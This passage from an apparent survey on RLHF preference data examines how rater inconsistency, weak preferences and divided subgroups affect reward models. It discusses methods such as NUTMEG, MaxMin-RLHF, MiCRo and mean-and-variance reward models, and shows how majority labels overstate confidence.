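| One person judges the same pair twice | 100% repeat their answer | 58% repeat it | 58% repeat it |
| One person judges ten similar pairs | 10 or 0 votes for A's style | about 7 votes | about 7 votes |
| A's lead triples | depends on what each side values | 93% pick A | 70% pick A |
| Raters report strength | strong, in both directions | slight, or a tie | strong, mostly for A |

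Someone who picks A 70% of the time gives the same answer twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, while someone with a firm preference almost always repeats their answer. Asking the same person twice can therefore reveal a divided population, but it can't distinguish a weak preference from a random mistake.

A developer can tell a weak preference from random mistakes by using pairs with a larger difference in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 70% share of votes corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85, and tripling that gap raises the share to 93%. Random mistakes, like those modeled in Crowd-BT, occur at the same rate whatever the gap.

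Repeated judgments can also measure a mixture of causes. In all three populations, two different people disagree 42% of the time. Suppose that people contradict their own earlier answers 21% of the time. Half of the disagreement between people then comes from lasting differences, and the other half would occur even if everyone had the same taste. In general, the lasting share is

1 − (how often people disagree with themselves) / (how often they disagree with each other).

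When raters answer the same question twice, remembering their first answer makes them look more consistent than they are. A repeated mistake can also be counted as a lasting difference between raters, since a person who misses a false statement on Monday will probably miss it again on Thursday. Pointing out the false statement and asking again would reveal the mistake.

Tracking raters across different pairs requires no repeated ratings, but it reveals only differences between raters that recur. For example, a rater who always prefers the shorter response will stand out over ten pairs that differ in length, but not over ten that differ only in tone.

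### When people judge the same pair twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to notes about the participant and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| Strength of the original preference | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
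|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If everyone picked their favorite 80% of the time, they would repeat their choice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The repeat rate for "slightly better" is almost exactly that of the lukewarm population. Even the "much better" rate implies that people pick their favorite only about 85% of the time.

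Treating the 75 judgments as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 77% for the share of choices repeated, and the true uncertainty is larger because the judgments came from only ten people. The difference between slight and strong preferences could easily be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", which presumably counts as failing to repeat the choice, so in some of the 32% the participant may have lost a preference rather than reversed it.

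The test also can't show how much of a panel's disagreement is lasting, because each participant judged responses to their own queries and no two people judged the same pair. The returning participants disagreed with their own earlier judgments slightly more often than InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with each other (about 27% of comparisons), but the tasks were very different.

Because consistency was low, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on "much better" judgments, which left 291 pairs. This gives cleaner labels but removes the pairs that would teach a reward model to recognize a small gap.

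### Votes with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this kind of instability should come before any question about how to combine votes. If a person has no view about two responses, there is no preference for a majority vote to find or for a pluralistic method to protect. They distinguish four kinds of answer and recommend a different treatment for each:

- A non-attitude has no preference behind it, so developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
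- A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It contains some information, but developers should interpret it with caution and improve the way they ask.
- A measurement artifact comes from a confusing task or a careless reading, so developers should fix the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference stays fairly stable across occasions and wordings, and developers can train on it.

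They looked for unstable answers in PRISM, the dataset of rated conversations that Raj used, and in PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. In PRISM they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). They also report that the median person was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Both figures can be correct only if a few people supplied a large share of the consistent pairs, or if the median leaves out people who were always consistent.

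In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt and response were exactly the same. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 points and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The team classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

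That breakdown is little guide to how common non-attitudes are, because the team selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. The label also depends largely on the content of the exchange. An unstable rating of a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives no basis for a preference, while an unstable rating of a political answer counts as constructed. It is unsurprising, then, that all the inconsistencies on generic content were labeled non-attitudes.

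Ratings are also probably less stable than comparisons. A greeting has no obvious score out of 100, and a person who rates more generously one day than the next will appear to have changed their mind. In a comparison, that shift would apply to both responses and cancel out.

PluriHarms compared scores for prompts with similar meanings. Over a third of these scores differed by 15 points or more, but that figure includes prompts whose meanings did differ. Among 281 observations of equivalent prompts, 29% differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a rewording of it.

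When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's harm classification changed for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. They conclude that inconsistency biases the results toward permissiveness rather than averaging out as noise.

Another possible explanation for the 13 points is arithmetic. Someone who scores almost everything above 90 can hardly produce a 15-point difference, so severe raters will look consistent for that reason alone. Filtering by consistency would then remove people with milder views, and the labels would change because different people were voting. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They also found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so developers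 can't avoid it by recruiting different people.

Raj found some evidence of stability in the same PRISM data. He estimated each person's slope and offset from their earlier ratings and used them to predict later ones. This reduced the error by 7.55%, almost as much as when he split the ratings at random. People's leniency therefore seems to last, even though their individual scores fluctuate. Many votes from one person can likewise reveal a stable pattern in their tastes, even when no single vote is reliable.

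A Bradley–Terry model handles some non-attitudes well without identifying them. If everyone votes at random between two greetings, about half choose each, and the model correctly learns a reward gap near 0. The damage is greater when raters with no preference follow a habit, such as picking the longer response, or when their votes dilute those of people who do have a view. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly say that models of random choice can't distinguish missing preferences from reactions to wording or order.

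### Do dissenters misread the text?

Asking raters for reasons can help rule out careless reading. HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, has three labels per post, each of them hateful, offensive or normal, and records the words each rater highlighted to justify their label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses these highlights to test whether dissent came from misreading.

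About half the posts had at least one dissenting label. On 405 of the 950 contested posts in the test set (42.6%), raters split only between "hateful" and "offensive", so they all agreed that something was wrong but disagreed about how bad it was. Raters who chose different labels on these posts highlighted much the same words. We can measure the overlap between two raters' highlights by dividing the number of words both highlighted by the number that either highlighted. This overlap was above one half in 58% of the pairs who chose different labels. The average overlap was 0.586 for raters who disagreed about the label and 0.568 for raters who agreed, a difference well within chance.

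This is good evidence that most dissenters had read the post. Some overlap would occur anyway because posts are short, but carelessness should have made it lower among people who disagreed. But the highlights don't distinguish a divided population from one with weak preferences. A person can notice the same slur twice and call it hateful one day and offensive the next. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post can't distinguish different thresholds from noise. The dataset identifies its raters, so one could check whether the same people are consistently more likely to choose "hateful".

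The team also trained three text classifiers, one on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one with a separate output for each of 106 raters. All three matched the majority label on 80% to 83% of unanimous posts but only 55% to 58% of contested ones. The team takes this as evidence that no training method can recover what the vote discarded. However, the test counts the majority label as correct even when one rater in three rejected it, so a model that learned the dissenter's view would lose points. Division, weak preference and error can all make a 2–1 label hard to predict, so the low accuracy doesn't show which of them caused the split.

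### How reliability models treat a consistent minority

The Dawid–Skene model uses each rater's votes on other pairs, so it has more information than a single panel's votes provide. But it assumes each pair has one correct answer, so it treats a minority's different tastes as errors.

Suppose a subgroup disagrees with the majority on 90% of pairs. The model will estimate that its members are about 10% accurate. When one of them votes for B, the model multiplies the odds of A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, as it would for someone who had misread the instructions. If the other two raters are 90% accurate and vote for A, the odds of A become 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, the same as for a 3–0 vote by raters with 90% accuracy. The dissenter's sincere vote for B has therefore made the model more confident in A.

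Flipping a rater's votes is the right treatment if the rater pressed the wrong button throughout. But a rater who holds the opposite preference can cast identical votes, and the sensitivity model can't distinguish the two.

A subgroup with milder differences loses influence in another way. If its members disagree with the majority on half of all pairs, the model will estimate that they are 50% accurate and ignore their votes on every pair, including pairs where they share the majority's taste and could have helped correct a mistake.

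### A separate answer for each subgroup

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, address this by giving each subgroup its own correct answer. Their model extends MACE, a 2013 model that assumes one hidden answer per item and estimates how often each rater ignores it. NUTMEG assumes that votes arise as follows:

1. Each item has a hidden answer for each subgroup, and all answers are equally likely beforehand.
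2. Each rater has a competence, which is the probability of giving their own subgroup's answer.
3. The rest of the time, the rater answers from a personal habit, such as always choosing the first option. Ivey and colleagues call this spam, although it covers honest mistakes as well.

The developer must tell the model which subgroup each rater belongs to. The model then estimates the hidden answers and the competences together.

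Suppose that two raters from the majority subgroup choose A and one rater from the minority subgroup chooses B. Each has a competence of 0.8 and is equally likely to choose A or B when spamming, so each gives their subgroup's answer 90% of the time. A model with one hidden answer gives a probability of 0.90 that A is correct. NUTMEG gives a probability of 0.988 that the majority's answer is A and 0.90 that the minority's answer is B.

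Ivey and colleagues tested the model on simulated data with 150 raters, 20% of whom belonged to a minority. Each of the 500 items had two possible answers and received five votes. They varied the share of items on which the two subgroups disagreed (0 to 100%) and the average rate of spam (0 to 25%).

MACE, the Dawid–Skene model, majority vote and two other methods all recovered the majority's answers well but did worse on the minority's answers as the subgroups diverged. This is inevitable for a method that produces one answer per item. If the subgroups differ on 20% of items, even a perfect estimate of the majority's answers matches the minority's on only 80%. NUTMEG recovered most of the answers for both subgroups. Raising the spam rate from 0 to 25% lowered its accuracy for the minority by an average of 4.22%.

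NUTMEG was also better at recognizing competent raters. Its estimates of their competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A developer who used MACE to decide which raters to dismiss would therefore make more mistakes.

The main obstacle is that small panels often contain nobody from the minority. If developers choose raters at random, the share of items without a single minority vote is:

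| Minority's share of raters | 3 votes per item | 5 votes per item | 15 votes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 21% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 4% |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 0.5% |

For these items, NUTMEG estimates the minority's answer from other items on which the majority gave the same answer. In a second simulation, with 10% spam and disagreement on 20% of items, it reached 92% accuracy for a minority of 30% with five votes per item. For a minority of 10%, it would have needed more than 15 votes per item. This is because, as the table shows, it takes about 17 votes to include a member of a 10% minority as often as five votes include a member of a 30% minority. Deliberately assigning minority raters to items would be much cheaper than enlarging every panel.

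NUTMEG also overestimates how often the subgroups disagree when the true rate is very low, and underestimates it when the rate is very high. One likely reason is that it assumes, before seeing any votes, that the subgroups' answers are unrelated. A careless vote from the only minority rater on an item can then register as a disagreement between the subgroups, even if they agree on almost every other item.

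NUTMEG assumes that everyone in a subgroup would give the same answer if they tried, so it has to treat disagreement caused by a weak preference as spam. With two options and even guessing, it can produce a 70–30 split only if competence is 0.4, which means that raters ignore the question 60% of the time. The model can therefore tell error from a division between known subgroups, but not from a mild preference that everyone shares.

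### Do demographics identify the right subgroups?

Ivey and colleagues used real labels for politeness and offensiveness and grouped the raters by gender, age, race or education. They trained classifiers on the combined labels and measured how closely the predictions matched the spread of votes from new raters in each subgroup. For politeness, predictions matched more closely after training on NUTMEG's labels than after training on majority labels, MACE's labels or the separate votes. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference.

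Their explanation for the second result is that the subgroups didn't differ systematically in what they found offensive. People disagreed a lot, for instance over encouraging remarks that contained swearing, but their demographic group only weakly predicted which side they took.

This fits Raj's finding that demographic traits explained almost none of the variation in PRISM's rater parameters. No trait, including region, education and political orientation, had a reliable effect on the slope that links a person's ratings to the shared reward. If one of these groups had strongly opposed tastes, its members' slopes should have been unusually low.

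Demographic groups may still differ. The slope concerns only one reward, learned from everyone's votes, and two groups can follow that reward equally well while disagreeing about something it doesn't measure. Ivey and colleagues also cite studies in which demographics explained a substantial part of the disagreement about offensive language. But a developer who sorts raters by age and gender and finds no difference can't conclude that all the raters have the same taste, because those who like long answers may come from every age group.

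### Finding subgroups from the votes

A mixture model can look for subgroups without demographic information. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train several reward models and let the votes decide which one suits each rater. They use a form of the EM algorithm:

1. Start with one reward model for each subgroup.
2. For each rater, multiply the probabilities that a reward model gives to all of that rater's votes. Assign the rater to the model with the highest product.
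3. Retrain each reward model on the votes of its assigned raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Suppose one reward model gives shorter responses a 70% chance of winning and another gives them 30%. If a rater chooses the shorter response in eight of ten pairs, those choices are (0.7/0.3)⁶, or about 160, times as likely under the first model as under the second. The exponent is 6 because the two votes for longer responses cancel two of the eight for shorter ones. A single vote for a shorter response would give a ratio of only 2.3.

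The number of votes per rater therefore matters a lot, and only votes on pairs where the subgroups disagree help identify a rater's subgroup. If the subgroups disagree on a quarter of pairs, only about five of a typical HelpSteer3-Preference rater's 20 votes are informative. If each of those five votes has a 70% chance of matching the preference of the rater's subgroup, the algorithm would put 16% of raters in the wrong subgroup, even if both reward models were correct.

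Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on 60 simulated users. They instructed GPT-4 to prefer one style for 30 of the users and a different style for the other 30. By the fourth round, the algorithm had assigned every user correctly in all three datasets. This shows that the procedure works when the subgroups are equally large, the developer knows there are two, and a language model follows its instructions consistently. Human raters who contradict themselves after three days will be harder to sort.

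The team also showed what happens without separate reward models. They trained one model on everyone's votes and varied the relative size of the two groups:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the loss occurs by the time one group is twice as large as the other. At a 10:1 ratio, the model predicts the minority's choices worse than a coin flip. Keeping every vote therefore doesn't protect a minority if a single reward model has to fit all the votes.

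### What a mixture can learn without knowing who voted

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, drop the requirement to know which votes came from the same person. Their model predicts that A beats B with probability

w₁σ(r₁(A) − r₁(B)) + … + w_Kσ(r_K(A) − r_K(B)),

where r₁ to r_K are different reward functions and the weights w add up to 1. A small network sets the weights from the prompt, so a question about code can rely on a different reward function than a request for a story.

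Without rater identities, though, the model has the problem from the opening calculation. If two subgroups with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 have firm, opposite preferences, A has a 70% chance of being chosen on that pair. A single Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 0.85 predicts the same chance and has the same training loss. Rater identities distinguish the two cases by showing which votes came from the same person. If each person judges two pairs that raise the same issue, everyone in the divided population gives matching answers, while 42% of people in the population with a weak preference give one answer of each kind.

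Shen and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error when subgroups differ. They measure that error against a predictor that knows which subgroup cast each vote. That predictor would make no errors in the divided population, but neither a single model nor a mixture that doesn't know the subgroup can match it. The mixture can fit anonymous votes better than a single model only if the votes show patterns across many pairs that no single set of scores can produce, or if each of its reward functions is too simple to fit the combined votes alone.

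Their experiments look for different qualities in responses, not different people. They took datasets that judge responses on several qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and turned each quality into a separate set of comparisons. They then trained the mixture on all the comparisons together, without the quality labels. On HelpSteer2, the mixture's best reward function for each quality averaged 81.1% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for a single reward model. On a second dataset, RPR, the figures were 92.1% and 65.9%. Choosing the best function for each quality gives the mixture an advantage, but the RPR gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

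A mixture model can recover distinct standards of judgment from anonymous votes when those standards conflict often enough. But the standards may not belong to different people. One person may want correctness when asking about medicine and humor when asking for a limerick.

### How many subgroups, and how much overlap?

Someone has to choose the number of subgroups. Chakraborty and colleagues used two because they had created two subgroups. Shen and colleagues used five reward functions for HelpSteer2's five qualities and ten for RPR's nine. They found that too few functions lowered accuracy, while extra ones did little harm because the model gave them small weights. But extra functions also made it harder to learn which one to use for which request, so the team suggests merging functions whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out pairs.

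Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group raters by how often each pair agrees on items both have labeled. The researchers set the number of groups to the smallest number of labels on any item, and prefer an odd number to avoid ties. Their Nigerian Pidgin dataset had eleven raters and at least three labels per post, so they used three groups. The rule is convenient, but the number of labels a developer could afford has no connection to the number of viewpoints among the raters. Belay and colleagues also evaluate their models against majority labels, so their reported improvements aren't evidence that the groups preserve minority views.

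If the data show who cast each vote, a better test is to hold back some of each rater's votes and see what number of subgroups predicts them best. A second subgroup would improve the predictions a lot if the population were divided, but wouldn't improve them if raters shared a weak preference.

Raters can be compared directly only if they have judged the same items, and preference datasets provide very little overlap. If MultiPref assigned its pairs at random, any two of its raters would share between two and four pairs on average, far too few to measure agreement. HelpSteer3-Preference is much sparser. With three votes per pair and 6,400 raters, only about one in 170 pairings of raters would share even one item.

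MaxMin-RLHF avoids this requirement by comparing each rater with a reward model instead of with other raters. Two people who never saw the same responses can still be placed in the same subgroup if both tend to choose the shorter one. This requires the reward models to generalize well from one pair of responses to another, which is difficult when a subgroup is small and has few votes.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues in which a majority prefers positive film reviews and a minority prefers short ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the population before the method served it roughly as well as the majority. The paper explains this with an error bound for each subgroup's reward model. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of votes from that subgroup, so it is about three times as large for a 10%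 minority as for the other 90%.

As a remedy, Mukherjee and colleagues learn a set of features from everyone's votes and let each subgroup weigh them differently. Both groups might care about accuracy and length, for example, but in different proportions. The minority's few votes then only have to determine a handful of weights. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF, with the clearest benefits for small minorities. Their analysis assumes the developer already knows each rater's subgroup. Otherwise, they suggest sorting the raters with the MaxMin-RLHF algorithm, which needs enough informative votes from each person.

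## What happens to reward models trained on majority labels?

The arithmetic of voting implies that a reward model trained on majority labels will overstate how strongly people prefer one response to another. Zhang and colleagues tested this on real preference data from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each dataset, they trained two Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. One was trained on majority labels and the other on every vote, with each vote as a separate training example.

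### Majority labels exaggerate certainty

The team measured each model's confidence on held-out pairs, 500 from MultiPref and 576 from HelpSteer2. Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to the response it scores higher, so it can't fall below 50%.

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
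| Agreed preference | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Agreed tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverging, significant both ways | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| All pairs | 76.2% | 64.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |

In an agreed preference, no rater preferred the response the majority rejected. In an agreed tie, most raters declared a tie. In a diverging pair, raters preferred different responses, and at least one preference was more than slight.

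Training on every vote instead of the majority label lowered the reward model's confidence at every level of agreement. On MultiPref, average confidence fell from 76.2% to 64.7%. These figures correspond to reward gaps of 1.16 and 0.61, so the majority labels made the gap about 1.9 times as large. That is roughly the expected effect of a vote among four raters, which for weak preferences should inflate the gap by a factor of 1.5 if a coin toss settles 2–2 splits and 2.4 if the developer drops them. On HelpSteer2, the majority labels made the gap only about 1.2 times as large.

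The lower confidence of the models trained on all votes is also better calibrated. On MultiPref, the all-votes model had an average confidence of 64.7% and predicted 64.8% of individual votes correctly, while the majority-label model was 76.2% confident but only 66.3% accurate. On HelpSteer2, the all-votes model was 68.8% confident and 67.8% accurate, and the majority-label model was 72.5% confident and 68.3% accurate. These comparisons are rough, because the confidence figures include pairs that most raters called ties. Majority labels gave slightly higher accuracy on both datasets, but differences of 1.5 and 0.5 points could easily be chance in tests this small.

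In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared majority labels with soft labels on more datasets. They tested the reward models on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, and measured cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer). Lower scores are better, and a model that always assigns 50% scores 0.693.

| Training data | Model size | Accuracy, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels | Cross-entropy, majority labels |
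|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1 billion | 55.6% | 56.2% | 0.696 | 0.888 |
| MultiPref | 8 billion | 60.4% | 59.9% | 0.663 | 0.911 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1 billion | 57.3% | 57.4% | 0.679 | 0.678 |
| HelpSteer2 | 8 billion | 60.4% | 60.0% | 0.732 | 0.669 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1 billion | 59.0% | 59.0% | 0.883 | 1.002 |
| PersonalLLM | 1 billion | 57.5% | 58.5% | 0.759 | 1.232 |

Training a reward model on majority labels instead of soft labels hardly changes its accuracy but often worsens its cross-entropy. The larger MultiPref model trained on majority labels picked the right response 60% of the time, yet its cross-entropy was worse than if it had assigned 50% to every pair. HelpSteer2 is an exception, since soft labels made no difference to the smaller model and made the larger one worse. The PersonalLLM votes come from ten reward models rather than people. Fang and colleagues discarded every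 pair with an exactly even vote, so even the soft-label models were not trained on those pairs.

### Keeping every vote did not expose divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues' models were no better at identifying disagreement when their overall calibration improved. The MultiPref model trained on majority labels was about as confident on diverging pairs as on pairs where raters agreed on a preference, and it was most confident where raters had significant preferences in opposite directions. The model trained on all votes was less confident but showed the same pattern.

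Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model detects divided pairs using the area under the ROC curve. This score is the probability that the model gives a smaller reward gap to a randomly chosen strongly divided pair than to a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. On MultiPref, the majority-label model scored 0.458 and the all-votes model 0.438. On HelpSteer2, they scored 0.482 and 0.489. The MultiPref test set had only 74 strongly divided pairs, so each MultiPref score has a standard error of about 0.04. None of the four scores is clearly different from chance, and the drop from 0.458 to 0.438 is not evidence that keeping every vote makes detection worse.

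A single score can't separate a divided population from a lukewarm one, because both can produce the same vote share. But this test was easier, because the models only had to separate divided pairs from agreed ones, which have different vote shares. A single-score model that predicted vote shares perfectly would do well on it, so the single-score form can't fully explain the models' results.

The detection measure is probably part of the problem, because it treats a small reward gap as a sign of division. A reward model also predicts a small gap when two responses are nearly the same, and few people feel strongly about those. Divisive pairs often differ in an obvious way, like the 356-word and 53-word answers about necklaces. If longer answers usually win in the training data, the model will give the long answer a clearly higher reward even when raters disagree about which is better. This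 would explain why confidence was lowest on agreed ties and highest on MultiPref's most divided pairs.

The amount of data matters too. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, and four votes per pair give a poor estimate of how a population would divide. If 75% of people prefer A, a panel of four is unanimous for A 32% of the time. Some pairs that count as agreed would therefore have split with different raters, which weakens the training signal and makes a perfect detection score unattainable. The Bradley–Terry models were also trained only on which response each rater preferred, not on whether the preference was slight or significant, which is part of the definition of a diverging pair.

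### Predicting a spread of scores

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the single score with a normal distribution. For each response the model predicts a mean μ, which represents its average appeal, and a standard deviation σ, which represents how much people differ about it. The reward gap between A and B then has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

The correlation ρ accounts for a rater's tendency to like or dislike similar responses together. The team set ρ in proportion to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, and used it only in training.

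They divided the scale into regions to connect the distribution to votes. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a gap from 0.5 to 1.5 means A is slightly better, and a larger gap means A is significantly better. Negative gaps work the same way for B. The example below shows two pairs with a mean gap of 0.

| Standard deviation of the gap | B significantly better | B slightly better | Tie | A slightly better | A significantly better |
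|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 31% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 31% |

A single-score model would treat a pair that few people care about the same as a pair that divides them. A model that gives each response a mean and a standard deviation can distinguish the two. Training adjusts these values until the predicted shares match the raters' answers as closely as possible. To find divided pairs, the team computed |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), where a low value indicates division, and chose λ on a separate set of 500 examples.

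They also trained a five-way classifier on HelpSteer2 to predict the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 for a single response. It can assign high probability to both 1 and 5 and little to the ratings in between, which a normal distribution can't do. The classifier flags a response as divisive when it predicts that some raters will give it a 1 and others a 5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
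|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Single predicted rating, all votes | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

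The new mean-and-variance model detected divided pairs better than chance without losing accuracy. The earlier version learned only from which response won and ignored ties, and its accuracy on MultiPref was close to guessing, so the graded answers seem to help a great deal. The model that predicts a single rating also learned from every 1–5 score but still didn't detect divided pairs, so detection requires both graded answers and a model that can represent their spread.

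Even the model that detects disagreement best ranks a pair that raters agreed on as more divisive than one they disagreed on about 35% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such models to remove divisive pairs during RLHF or handle them separately. At this error rate, a developer who removed the flagged pairs would also lose many that raters agreed on.

### Why comparisons alone cannot fix the spread

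Fang and colleagues point out a basic problem with learning a variance from comparisons that record only a winner. In the normal model, the probability that a rater prefers A depends on the mean gap divided by its standard deviation. A mean gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives A 69% of the votes, and so does a gap of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. The votes therefore can't determine the size of the gap or the standard deviation, just as they can't determine the size of rewards or rater sensitivities.

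Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so this multiplier could differ from one prompt to the next without changing any predicted vote. A difference in variance between two prompts might then mean nothing, which is a problem for a developer who wants to use variance to find divisive prompts. Zhang and colleagues' model partly avoids the problem because its boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5 fix the unit of measurement.

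Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels for each response, which they call anchors. One records whether the response clears a low bar and the other whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and half of people's judgments put a response above the high bar. If 84% put it above the low bar, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 1. If only 69% do, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The team proves that the two shares are enough to find the mean and standard deviation in general. In a simulation where both values were known, the anchored model recovered them.

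For real data the team had no such human labels, so they generated substitutes with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with one of two DeepSeek language models acting as a judge. They set the bars at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the resulting scores. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter models on PPE-P and on RewardBench, another set of pairs with a known better response. The last row gives the range across the three sources of anchors.

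| Reward model | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer2, RewardBench | HelpSteer2, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 69.0% | 59.9% | 85.1% | 60.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 60.4% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.3% | 60.9% | 88.2% | 60.4% |
| Mean and variance, two anchors | 80.7–83.1% | 60.5–61.3% | 87.6–88.8% | 61.3–61.8% |

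The three anchor sources score between 82% and 93% on RewardBench by themselves, so the anchored models' gains there may come from learning from better judges and have little to do with variance. A Bradley–Terry model given the same extra labels would have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The anchors also don't measure human disagreement. The theory assumes that each anchor label reflects a draw from the range of people's opinions, but Skywork gives each response one fixed score. A model trained on such labels can learn how hard that score is to predict rather than how much people differ. Fang and colleagues report accuracy and calibration, and show that anchors weaken the correlation between the predicted mean and standard deviation. They don't report whether the standard deviation is larger on pairs the raters disagreed on.

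### Diffusion reward models

A normal distribution has one peak, so it fits badly when half of raters love a response and the other half hate it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from image generation that can produce distributions with any number of peaks. A frozen language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers. Guided by those numbers, a small network then starts from a random reward and removes noise from it in ten steps. Each random start can lead to a different reward, so the process is repeated 32 times to sample the distribution.

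The team compared these samples with the repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the predicted distributions differed from the human ones by an average of 0.80 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the diffusion model did better on one measure and the baseline did slightly better on two others.

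The predictions had separate peaks more often when raters disagreed. For helpfulness, they had separate peaks on 63.2% of responses with both low and high ratings, and on 37.6% of those whose ratings were within a point of each other. The predictions therefore reflect some of the disagreement, but they also show a split on many responses that raters largely agreed about. One likely reason is that the model was trained on one combined score per response and quality, not on individual votes, so any spread in its predictions has to come from similar responses with different scores.

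On a set of reward-model benchmarks, the main version of the diffusion model averaged 66.2%. ArmoRM, a single-score model with the same training data, averaged 62.3%, and QRM, which predicts a fixed set of quantiles, averaged 64.1%. Much of the difference comes from one benchmark, RMB. Without it, the diffusion model averages 63.9%, ArmoRM 61.9% and QRM 64.7%.

### Vote shares or single votes?

Soft labels and separate votes have the same average loss, but they can produce different models. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared them on the CIFAR-10H images, each labeled by about 50 people. With soft labels, the network is trained on the same vote share for an image in every pass through the data, while with separate votes it is trained on one actual vote per pass, drawn at random or taken in rotation. If two of three raters chose "cat", the separate-vote network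 is trained on "cat" in about two passes out of three.

The researchers drew a limited number of votes for each image to imitate small panels. They then used cross-entropy to measure how well the network predicted the full set of human labels on new images.

| Votes per image | Soft labels | One random vote per pass | Votes in rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
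| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Single votes did better than soft labels in every row. The advantage was largest for images whose few votes misrepresented the full set, which suggests that a network memorizes an inaccurate soft label more easily than a label that keeps changing. The evidence is suggestive at best, because each figure averages five runs and no individual comparison remains significant after correcting for all twelve. Soft labels also did worse with 50 votes than with 25, so chance variation is about as large as some of the differences in the table.

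When the network had all the votes, soft labels and random single votes scored almost the same, at 0.510 and 0.505. Majority labels scored worse, at 0.728. Accuracy with majority labels was only about one point lower, at 85.7%, so here too the main harm from voting was overconfidence. It isn't clear that the results carry over to preference data, where panels have three or four raters and judging a pair of responses is much harder than recognizing a cat in a picture.

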